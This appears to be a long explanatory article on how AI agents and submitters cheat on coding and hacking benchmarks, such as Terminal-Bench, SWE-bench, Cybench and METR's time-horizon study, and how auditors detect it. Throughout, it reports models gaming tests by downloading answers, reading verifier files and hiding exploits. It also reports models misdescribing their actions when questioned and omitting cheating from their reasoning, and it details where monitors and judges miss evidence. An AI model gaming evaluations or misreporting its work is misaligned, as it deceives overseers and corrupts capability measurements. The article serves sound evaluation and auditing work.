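ForgeCode scored 81.8%, while the same model in a clean harness scored about 71.7%. ForgeCode's agent begins each task by writing `AGENTS.md`, a file commonly used to give coding agents notes and instructions. According to Terminal-Bench, in multiple runs the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers scored those runs as zero but did not report removing the submission, as they had with the other two submissions.

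The 10-point gap is a poor measure of how much ForgeCode gained from the answers. Harnesses can differ by more than that for legitimate reasons, as Codex and Terminus 2 did because of speed, and ForgeCode could be a better harness than the one used for comparison. Rerunning ForgeCode with the answers blocked would separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the harness.

### The maintainers' new rules

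The rulings depend on distinguishing the model from the company that submits it. Terminal-Bench uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole, most often by finding a solution online. It uses "cheating" only for a submitter who alters the benchmark to gain an advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks. CAISI uses "cheating" more broadly, to cover what the model does. Terminal-Bench's definition doesn't require intent, so an accidental upload such as QuantFlow's still counts as cheating.

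| | Reward hacking | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The model | The submitter |
| Example | Downloading a solution | Uploading the tests with the agent |
| Penalty | The run scores zero | The maintainers take down the whole submission |
| What comes next | The submitter can challenge the finding | The maintainers decide case by case whether to allow another submission |

The Meerkat researchers, who built a tool for auditing trajectories, gave a different account of ForgeCode's `AGENTS.md` files. The penalty depends on where the solutions came from: only the affected runs lose credit if the agent found them while working, but the whole submission must be removed if ForgeCode supplied them. The maintainers based their ruling on their own account, in which the agent downloaded the solutions.

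Submitters must now provide a trajectory for every passing run, in a standard format. An LLM judge reads all of these, and the maintainers also run automatic checks for altered settings. They planned to publish the judge so that submitters could try it on their own results first. This would help an honest company find a leak before submitting, but a dishonest one could use the judge to adjust its agent until the results passed. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that verifiers became much easier to exploit once an attacker could read their code.

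The requirement covers only passing runs, so the trajectories can't show how often an agent tried an exploit and failed, or whether the verifier rejected correct work. The submitter also records the trajectories, and a log that starts with the agent's first message could leave out the setup step, where Pilot uploaded the tests. The maintainers acknowledge that they still rely on other people to find cheating after publication.

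### How Meerkat compares runs

Most LLM judges read one trajectory at a time. Meerkat first clusters similar trajectories, then an agent searches the clusters for a kind of violation that the auditor has described in ordinary language. The agent can investigate a suspicious cluster by reading more of its trajectories and comparing them with other runs, without having to read everything.

The agent opened test files in 415 of 429 Pilot runs. A judge who saw only one of these runs could reasonably let it pass, because coding agents often read tests and the log may not show who put the files there. But the tasks cover many kinds of work, so the agent is unlikely to have found the tests on its own in nearly all of them. Something common to the runs must have supplied the files, and the harness is the obvious candidate.

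The comparison also needs runs from outside the submission. If nearly every Pilot run opens the tests, a search for unusual Pilot runs would flag the 14 that didn't. A length check has the same problem when most runs use the same exploit.

An evaluator can do a simple version of this without Meerkat by counting how often agents open each file in the submission and in other harnesses. The percentages below are invented, except for Pilot's 97%.

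| File | Submission being checked | Same model in other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| The task's input data | 88% | 90% |
| The project's README | 61% | 58% |
| The verifier's tests | 97% | 0% |

Only the last row stands out. The count requires no judgement about what an agent was trying to do, but the evaluator has to identify the verifier's files correctly. If the harness renamed the folder or copied its contents into the prompt, the row would disappear. Grouping runs by similarity can catch some of those cases, because the runs may still share the same unexplained knowledge.

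### Solutions in the prompt on HAL

Comparing runs also exposed a fault in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which publishes results for many models. One of its benchmarks has 307 programming problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO). For 107 of them, the agent received the solution along with the problem. This happened with all 12 models.

Models don't control what the harness shows them, and 12 different models are unlikely to have found the same solutions to the same 107 problems independently. The likely cause is a bug in retrieval, the step that looks up material to help the agent. A harness of this kind is supposed to supply worked examples from similar problems, but if it doesn't exclude the current problem, it may retrieve that problem as the closest match.

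The bug gave all the models the same help, but it still distorted the comparison between them. Suppose one model can solve 60% of the problems on its own and another 30%, and each copies all 107 inserted solutions correctly.

- The first passes 107 + 120 = 227 problems and scores 74%.
- The second passes 107 + 60 = 167 problems and scores 54%.

The gap has shrunk from 30 points to less than 20. Models don't always use the help they get, so the real effect could be smaller. Anyone with the results for each problem can avoid the issue by scoring the 200 unaffected problems separately, though those may be harder or easier than the rest.

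### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR found a different kind of fault before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR could identify many of the model's exploits, but the result depended almost entirely on how it treated them.

In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could assign these runs a zero, leave them out or accept the verifier's pass. The three methods gave very different time horizons:

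| Treatment of exploits | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Exploits on long tasks can greatly affect this estimate. For example, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person about 16 hours. It passes six without an exploit, fails six and uses an exploit in the other eight.

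- If exploits count as failures, it passes 6 of 20, or 30%.
- If they are left out, it passes 6 of 12, or 50%.
- If they count as successes, it passes 14 of 20, or 70%.

From these runs alone, the time horizon would be below 16 hours with the first method, about 16 hours with the second and above 16 hours with the third, even if everyone agreed on what happened in each run.

METR's standard method is to count exploits as failures. This avoids crediting the model for work it didn't do, but it also treats every exploited task as one the model couldn't have solved, which is often untrue. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up far more fixes in Cursor's tests than it needed, and IQuest-Coder seems to have done the same. The 11.3-hour estimate may therefore understate what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. It could also be too high, because any exploit that METR missed still counts as a pass.

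Discarding the runs avoids guessing what the model would have done, but the estimate is then only valid if the tasks the model exploited are otherwise similar to the rest. If the model looks for an exploit mainly when it gets stuck, discarding those runs removes many of its likely failures and makes the estimate too high. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, which makes the interval too wide to be of much use as a measurement.

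If exploits count as successes, the estimate measures how long a task the model can get credit for by any means. That might interest someone studying how well the model attacks tests, but it doesn't measure software skill. The estimate of over 270 hours is also far outside the range METR considers reliable for this set of tasks. When a model appears to pass nearly everything, there are too few failures to show where its success rate would fall to half.

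METR published all three estimates and said that none was a robust measure of the model's capabilities. This was better than publishing only the 11.3 hours from its usual method, because readers couldn't have known how much that figure depended on how METR treated exploits. A fourth option is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did with some BrowseComp questions. This takes more work, and the model may find new loopholes, but it's the only one of the four options that tests whether the model can do those tasks without exploits.

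### What METR concluded without a reliable number

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and did not believe it would enable fully automated AI research. It based both conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores from other benchmarks, which OpenAI had supplied. Using other evidence was reasonable, but exploits could have inflated those scores too. Inflated scores would make the model look more capable than it is, so the error would probably not undermine METR's conclusion that it wasn't far ahead.

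METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not change the post's conclusions or tone. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which can help reveal what an agent is trying to do. METR found it fairly reassuring that so much open misbehaviour was detected, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR said it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less visibly, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

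METR's warning makes falling exploit rates harder to interpret. In Scale AI's audit, the rate dropped from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but the newer model's exploits may have been harder to see. Planting known exploits among GPT-6 Astra's trajectories would test whether the judges still catch them.

### The cases compared

| Result | Evidence of the fault | Where the fault lay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
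| IQuest-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, 81.4% | 122 of 500 runs looked up the repository's history | Outdated containers, which the agent exploited | The developers reran the benchmark and reported 76.2% |
| Pilot on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 415 of 429 runs opened the test files | The submitter's setup step | The maintainers removed it and invited a new submission |
| ForgeCode on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 81.8% | Solutions in `AGENTS.md` | The agent's downloads, according to the maintainers | The affected runs now score zero, and the same model scores about 71.7% in a clean harness |
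| OB-1 on Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Changed time limits | The submitter's settings | OpenBlock resubmitted |
| OB-1, encrypted answers | Solutions stored in the program file | The submitter's agent | The maintainers removed it, and OpenBlock apologised |
| 12 models on HAL's USACO benchmark | Solutions supplied for 107 of 307 problems | Probably the harness's retrieval step | The other 200 problems allow a cleaner comparison |
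| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | Estimates from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Exploits by the model | METR published three estimates and endorsed none |

### What evaluators disclose

IQuest-Coder's developers made a careless mistake, but they also published the trajectories that exposed it. A developer that keeps its trajectories private can make the same mistake and never have to correct it, so the number of known corrections is a poor guide to which developers run the most reliable evaluations.

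*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scores papers on whether they disclose certain facts, including the harness and the cost of running the evaluation. Papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on classical benchmarks, which don't involve an agent.

The scoring explains part of the difference, because classical benchmarks have no harness to describe and only the agent papers could lose marks for not describing one. But the agent papers also did worse on cost. The audit speculates that agent evaluations are expensive and that researchers would rather not draw attention to the expense. It covered only twelve papers, so the averages could change considerably in a larger sample.

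Every score of zero came from an omission, usually of something nobody had asked the researchers to report. None of the papers stated anything false about the facts in question. The audit therefore recommends having harnesses record and publish these details automatically, rather than relying on stricter peer review. This would work for facts such as the container version and the time limits. An automatic record of the container version could have alerted IQuest-Coder's developers, or their readers, to the outdated software. Automatic reporting wouldn't have helped with OB-1's encrypted solutions, because a harness reports only what its developers program it to report.

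*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) calls for "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, a leaderboard should publish each score with the results of any audit, the hidden requirements in the tests and the steps taken to prevent leaks. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard should also publish a separate score for that part.

OpenAI's reversals on SWE-bench Verified and, five months later, on SWE-bench Pro show why the second score matters. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in either case, so outsiders can't remove the flawed tasks and recalculate an old score. With a list of the flawed tasks, anyone who has task-by-task results could do this in minutes.

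Developers sometimes disclose a problem without saying how much it matters. In its launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI added a note to the model's SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. In its post for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported that its memorisation checks had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench benchmarks. These warnings help, but a reader who wants to compare two models needs the scores with the flagged problems removed.

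Faults are harder to catch in internal benchmarks, because outsiders can't run them. Ganhotra cites "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain what the tasks were or how it had checked them. It could keep the tasks private to protect them from contamination and still publish a null agent's score, the share of reference solutions that pass and the number of runs that crashed.

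Ganhotra's audit trail mostly describes the benchmark, but several of the faults in the table were in individual submissions. Information about Terminal-Bench's tasks could not have revealed that Pilot had uploaded the tests. Finding that required Pilot's own trajectories, so the rule requiring them is an important addition.

A passing run usually contains a working solution, so if its trajectory is published, later models may train on the solution and agents with internet access may find it. Submitters could reduce this risk by giving trajectories only to the maintainers or independent auditors, and publishing them once the benchmark is no longer in use. Private review would have been enough to catch Pilot. It might not have caught IQuest-Coder as quickly, because its developers ran the benchmark themselves and the fault was found by ordinary users with access to the files.

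## How often are these checks wrong, and how should they be combined?

The number of exploits an audit finds depends on which runs it covers, what counts as an exploit and how the auditors search. For example, in audits of the Cybench hacking challenges, CAISI found exploits in 0.3% of its logs, the Meerkat researchers in 3.4% of successful runs, and the security company Dreadnode in 37.1% of passes.

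*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, 2026) concludes that the problem is an order of magnitude worse than the earlier audits suggested. The three percentages alone can't support that conclusion, because they measure different things.

| | CAISI | Meerkat | Dreadnode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.3% of all runs | 16 of 464 passes | 78 of 210 passes |
| Models with exploits | o3 and GPT-5 | Four models | 21 of 22 models |
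| What counted | Passing by looking up the answer | Passing by finding a published solution or overwriting tests | Passing after any attempt to look up the answer or find it in the test environment |

### Putting the three audits on the same footing

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives CAISI's 0.3% as a share of all logs, including failed runs. Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks with no rule against cheating, and its 78 cases are 15.4% of those 506 runs. When both rates are calculated over all runs, Dreadnode's is about 50 times CAISI's, rather than about 120 times.

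Different definitions explain some of the remaining difference. CAISI counted a run only if looking up the answer led to a pass, and a person confirmed each case. Dreadnode counted any pass in which the agent searched for a published solution, even if the search found nothing useful. CAISI also saw many failed attempts. In one analysis of 14 models, every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses worked, so they don't count toward the 0.3%.

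Dreadnode also made it easier to look up answers. Its agents had tools for searching the web and fetching pages, while the agents CAISI caught had to download solutions with shell commands or Python. Of the 167 Dreadnode runs with an attempted exploit, 161 involved the web.

The prompt also made a large difference. Dreadnode repeated the tasks with a standard instruction to solve them legitimately, and again with a severe one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

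| Prompt | Runs with an attempted exploit | Passes with an exploit | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0% | 37.1% | 41.5% of runs |
| Standard | 18.6% | 14.7% | 42.2% of runs |
| Severe | 8.5% | 5.9% | 36.6% of runs |

With the severe prompt, the share of passes that involved an exploit is only a little above Meerkat's 3.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that default instructions in other evaluations may have suppressed some cheating.

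The models also differed. CAISI's logs were from 2025 or earlier, and only two of the more capable models in them succeeded by looking up answers. Dreadnode tested newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Nobody has run the same models under both sets of conditions, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from newer models and how much from the search tools, the prompt or the way each group looked for cheating. The three audits don't show that cheating grew a hundredfold, or that CAISI missed nearly all of it.

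### Did the exploits raise the scores?

Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold. For example, with no rule against cheating, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two of those passes showed no sign of an exploit. With the standard instruction, it passed 11 tasks, nine of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, eight of them clean, to 20, all clean.

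These models could evidently solve most of the tasks without the answers, much like the agents in Cursor's sealed runs. The total pass rate hardly changed with the standard instruction and fell by 5 points with the severe one. Removing every pass with a suspected exploit would have lowered the original score by 15 points, which is probably too large a correction.

Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so small differences for a single model mean little. When a model showed no sign of cheating under either of two prompts, its result on a task still differed between the two 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions from a difference of four tasks or fewer.

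### The same check on different exploits

Dreadnode first had an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every trajectory. The researchers inspected several hundred trajectories by hand and found that the judge did well on short ones but missed evidence in those with more than 100 messages. The average trajectory had about 111 messages. For example, the judge missed cases where the agent searched the whole file system for the secret string at around step 200.

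They therefore added a text search for competition names, words such as "writeup", and commands that read the file containing the secret string. This search produced many false alarms, because an agent that breaks into the target legitimately may have to run the same command. The judge then rechecked each case where the two methods disagreed, and a person settled any remaining disagreements.

The severe prompt changed which exploits the agents tried. Attempts involving the web fell from 161 to 25, while attempts to find the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. A check that caught every suspicious web search, and nothing else, would have found 96% of the attempted exploits when the prompt had no rule against cheating, but 58% (25 of 43) with the severe prompt. A true-positive rate measured under one prompt may therefore be badly wrong under another.

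Checking run length revealed a different fault. With the standard prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 runs within six messages and made no tool calls in 13 of them. The researchers excluded all 23 runs. Counting them would have made the model look honest, although it had hardly attempted the tasks.

### What a flag means for different models

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

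Suppose an evaluator applies the same check to 1,000 runs by each of four models in the tracker. Suppose also that the check, like the small detector that Belenky and colleagues trained without the agents' reasoning, catches 23% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

| Model | Exploits | Exploits flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 8 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
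| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) | 80 | 18 | 46 | 29% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (18.6%) | 186 | 43 | 41 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 628 | 144 | 19 | 89% |

A flag multiplies the odds of an exploit by 23/5, or 4.6, whatever the odds were before. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the odds rise from about 1 in 124 to about 1 in 27, so nearly every flag is still a false alarm. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, an exploit was more likely than not even before a flag.

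About 484 of the 837 unflagged runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash contain exploits, so a run by this model that passes the check is still more likely than not to be dishonest. Fewer than 1% of GPT-6.2 Astra's unflagged runs contain an exploit. An evaluator who relies only on flags would wrongly accuse Gemini 3.8 Flash and miss most of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating.

These rates come from different data, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't predict how the detector would perform on Gray Swan's tasks. The detector's rates come from command-line runs in which agents had been told to cheat. Gray Swan also uses a broad definition, which covers an agent that was asked to free space in a shared cache and deleted a large file another team was still using. A detector trained to recognise attacks on a verifier might well miss that.

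### Asking the agent whether it cheated

These checks miss a lot, so evaluators might also look to the agent itself for evidence. In its July 2026 study of cheating, AISI tested two ways of doing this: questioning the model afterwards and reading the reasoning it wrote while working.

The agents had to hack a simulated computer system to find a secret string, while staying within stated limits. AISI counted an action as cheating if it went outside those limits or broke an explicit rule. An LLM judge labelled whole trajectories and individual actions. AISI revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on exploits people had already found, but it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

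The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models. Three of them were also in Dreadnode's study.

| Model | AISI | Dreadnode, no rule | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
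| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – | – | – |

All these figures count attempts, successful or not. AISI's tasks included rules, which may be why its rates are well below those in Dreadnode's runs without rules. The two studies also used different tasks, tools and judges, and each Dreadnode figure comes from just 23 runs.

The order of the models in AISI's column is only partly reliable. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, chance could easily explain the differences among the three GPT models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview.

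An evaluator who relied on questioning the models afterwards would undercount the exploits. The models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it. AISI notes that this could be a genuine misunderstanding, so a false answer isn't necessarily a lie.

The written reasoning was also incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7 varies how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it wrote none for 87% of its cheating actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

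This limits the usefulness of detectors that read reasoning. Belenky and colleagues' detector caught far more exploits with reasoning than without it, but an agent like Opus 4.7 would often produce no reasoning for it to read. When reasoning is present, it can still be strong evidence that an exploit was deliberate. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then do it anyway.

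AISI checks its published capability results with both the judge and staff who read the transcripts. As far as the institute knows, none of those results includes a successful exploit.

### CAISI's panel of reviewers

CAISI's tool uses three models as reviewers, so one model's mistakes should matter less. Each reviewer gets the run's original score, the intended solution, and a rubric for the benchmark being checked. The rubric gives examples of what to include and exclude, and has a general category for exploits nobody anticipated. CAISI asks each reviewer to justify every detection and list the relevant messages, so that a person can check the claim without reading the whole trajectory.

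If a reviewer that finds nothing counts as zero, confidence ratings of 9, 8 and 0 average 5.7 and meet CAISI's cutoff of 5, while ratings of 10, 0 and 0 average 3.3 and don't. Two confident reviewers can therefore meet the cutoff when a third finds nothing, but one reviewer never can, even if it is the only one to notice a subtle exploit. To find as many exploits as possible, an evaluator could have a person check the cases that only one reviewer flagged.

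The panel helps more when its members make different mistakes. If each reviewer independently missed 20% of exploits, all three would miss a given exploit less than 1% of the time. But all three read the same rubric and may miss the same exploits, such as those where the evidence is deep in a long trajectory. METR's comparison of a judge with a high-score check had the advantage that the two methods relied on different signs.

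Reviewers need the score to say whether an exploit led to a pass, but seeing it could influence their judgement, so Cursor hid the results from its auditor. CAISI had people confirm every success it reported, which removes false alarms but can't recover exploits that the reviewers missed. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later joint paper with the UK institute and other evaluators that recommends designing and validating such tools in repeated rounds.

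### Reading every run

Some evaluators review every run, so they don't have to estimate how many exploits are in unreviewed runs. Desai and colleagues reviewed all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs with the help of an LLM judge, which gave each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 meant that the agent had taken at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the verifier, and 0.85 meant that the submitted work contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the verifier.

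By the lower threshold, 13.8% of runs included an attempt. The rate of submitted bypasses ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5, with 200 runs each. None of the submitted bypasses earned credit.

The audit found no successful bypass, which is strong evidence that the benchmark's defences stop the kinds of exploit the judge can detect. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds, because the audit would record an honest pass if an exploit fooled the verifier and left no trace. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how many exploits their audit missed.

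*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs. The researchers audited every trajectory for exploits and for failures that weren't the agent's fault. A run scored zero if the model had cheated intentionally and the exploit reached the graded work.

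This rule changed only eight scores, about 0.3% of the runs, and restoring them would not change the ranking. The other runs with such exploits had already scored zero. Before accepting a task, the builders told agents to score as highly as possible without doing the work, and sometimes gave them the verifier's code. The verifier also ran separately from the agent and used hidden cases, so few exploits could succeed.

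Auditing all 2,912 trajectories was reasonable even though it changed only eight scores, because nobody could have known that number beforehand. Model usage cost about $216,000 at list prices, or $74 per run, based on the published average costs. Having a judge read each run would probably add only modestly to that.

### TestJack's extra tests

Reading trajectories is a poor way to find work that is honest but wrong. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for false passes by writing new tests for work that has already passed.

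A model first lists the requirements in the task's instructions and notes which ones the official tests don't cover. It then examines the agent's code for likely faults and writes a test for each. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the agent's work fails it. A second model rejects the test if it checks for something the instructions don't require. This last step matters because the reference solution contains arbitrary choices, such as the wording of an error message, that a correct solution need not copy.

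In one task, the official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another. An agent's code cut off the end of the file to make it small enough, which left it unreadable. A test that decompresses the file would expose this. In another task, an agent's code gave the wrong result when a program assigned a list to a reversed copy of itself. That agent had probably just overlooked an unusual case.

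Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to 4,487 passes from five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them (34.4%):

| Benchmark | Passes | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

The overall figure mainly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the rejections. The figure is also far above Rajan's result for DeepSWE, where a model reviewer judged 0.9% of passing patches to be wrong. TestJack applies a much stricter standard because it searches for any input on which the work breaks a stated or implied requirement. Its rejections are easier to check than a judge's opinion because anyone can rerun the test, but people can still disagree about whether the instructions required that behaviour.

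The SWE-Marathon row seems to contradict the audit by Desai and colleagues, which found no successful exploits. Both can be right, since a pass can be false without cheating. TestJack's sample was also small, with 28 passes on two of the 20 tasks.

### When the cheaper version is barely better than chance

Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper version of the full TestJack audit on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It audits up to three randomly chosen passes per task and reuses the resulting tests on all the others. This cost $4,037, or about $1.40 per pass, compared with roughly $9 per pass for the full audit.

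The cheaper version found 72.4% of the passes that the full audit had rejected. But it rejected 1,863 passes in all, and the full audit had rejected only 49.2% of those. The full audit had rejected 43% of all the passes on these benchmarks, so picking passes at random would have matched its rejections nearly as often.

The cheaper version rejected about 57% of the 1,666 passes that the full audit cleared (its false-positive rate) and 72.4% of the passes that the full audit rejected. A rejection by the cheaper version therefore multiplies the odds that the full audit would also reject the pass by only 72.4/57, or about 1.3.

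Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague instructions. When a task doesn't say clearly what to do in some case, a test written for one agent's solution can reject many others that are just as reasonable. The full audit is also imperfect, and the shared tests may have caught some real faults that it missed. Still, an evaluator shouldn't lower a published score based on the shared tests alone.

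### Evidence outside the trajectory

A trajectory usually doesn't record how the harness prepared the verifier's input or collected the score. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) added records of these steps, taken from the computer that runs the evaluation. The resulting system was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a loophole or only had one available, compared with 36% for a detector that read only transcripts.

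Accuracy, like the reliability of a flag, depends on the mix of runs. People labelled 456 runs for this study, and 69% contained an exploit. If the test used the same mix, calling every run an exploit would have been 69% accurate, which is better than the transcript detector did.

Agents have tried to alter scoring logs, so evaluators need to keep their records where agents can't reach them. Even complete records sometimes need interpretation. In a task that involved matching a telecom company's customer records, one run worked out the matches from the supplied data and another downloaded the hidden answers. Both got full marks. To detect the cheating from a record of the download, someone would have to recognise that the file contained the answers.

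### Reviewing 1,000 passing runs

No single method is accurate enough to use alone, but evaluators can use cheap checks to choose which runs to examine with expensive ones. Suppose 1,000 passing runs contain 80 exploits that the evaluator doesn't know about. The cheap check again catches 23% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. It flags 64 runs, of which 18 contain exploits, and misses 62 exploits among the other 936 runs.

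The evaluator next draws a random sample of 150 unflagged runs, which will contain ten exploits on average. An LLM judge reads this sample and the 64 flagged runs. We assume it catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. Experts then read every run that the judge flags.

| | Flagged by the cheap check | Random sample of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the judge reads | 64 | 150 |
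| Exploits among them | 18 | 10 |
| Runs the experts read | 18 | 16 |
| Exploits the experts confirm | 16 | 9 |

The experts read 34 runs and confirm 25 exploits, 16 among the flagged runs and 9 in a random sample of 150 unflagged runs. The sample's rate of 6% implies about 56 exploits among all 936 unflagged runs, or 62 after dividing by 0.9 to allow for those the judge missed. The same correction raises the 16 among the flagged runs to 18, for an estimated total of 80. It would be a serious mistake to subtract only 25 passes and publish the corrected score, because an estimated 55 exploits would still count as passes.

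The estimate matches the true number because the example uses average results. A real sample of this size would give a range of roughly 50 to 130 exploits. That range is too wide to rank two similar models, but it still shows that the anomaly check missed most of the exploits.

The sample has to be random, because if the evaluator picks unflagged runs that look odd, the result can't be scaled up to the rest. Even if a random sample of 150 turned up no exploits, the true share could be as high as 2%, or about 19 of the 936 runs, and higher if the judge misses some.

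Since the estimate is so high, the evaluator should have the judge read the remaining 786 runs. The judge would flag about 84 more, and the experts would confirm about 47 of them. Altogether, the experts would have read 118 runs and found 72 of the 80 exploits.

If the judge is cheap, it makes sense to have it read all 1,000 runs from the start. This would cost about $10 at the cent per run that Belenky and colleagues estimated for GPT-5.4. The cheap check would then add little, since it would probably catch only about two of the eight exploits that the judge missed, and the experts would have to read about 44 more honest runs. The check is more useful when trajectories are so long that the judge becomes expensive or, as Dreadnode found, misses evidence.

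The correction requires the judge's true-positive rate, which is hard to measure on ordinary runs. Experts could read some of the runs that the judge cleared, but in this example only three of the 180 runs it cleared in the first round contain an exploit, so they would probably find none. Planted exploits give a better test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable exploits into command-line tasks, so that a program can tell when an agent uses one without a person or a judge.

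An evaluator could run agents on such tasks and give the judge 50 trajectories known to contain exploits. If the judge caught 45, its true-positive rate would probably be between 79% and 96%. The rate could be lower for exploits that nobody thought to plant.

Experts make mistakes too. Two Scale AI researchers disagreed about whether a pass was legitimate in five of 39 cases, so it's worth having two people read the same runs independently. If they often disagree, the evaluator should publish the score under both the stricter and the more lenient reading.
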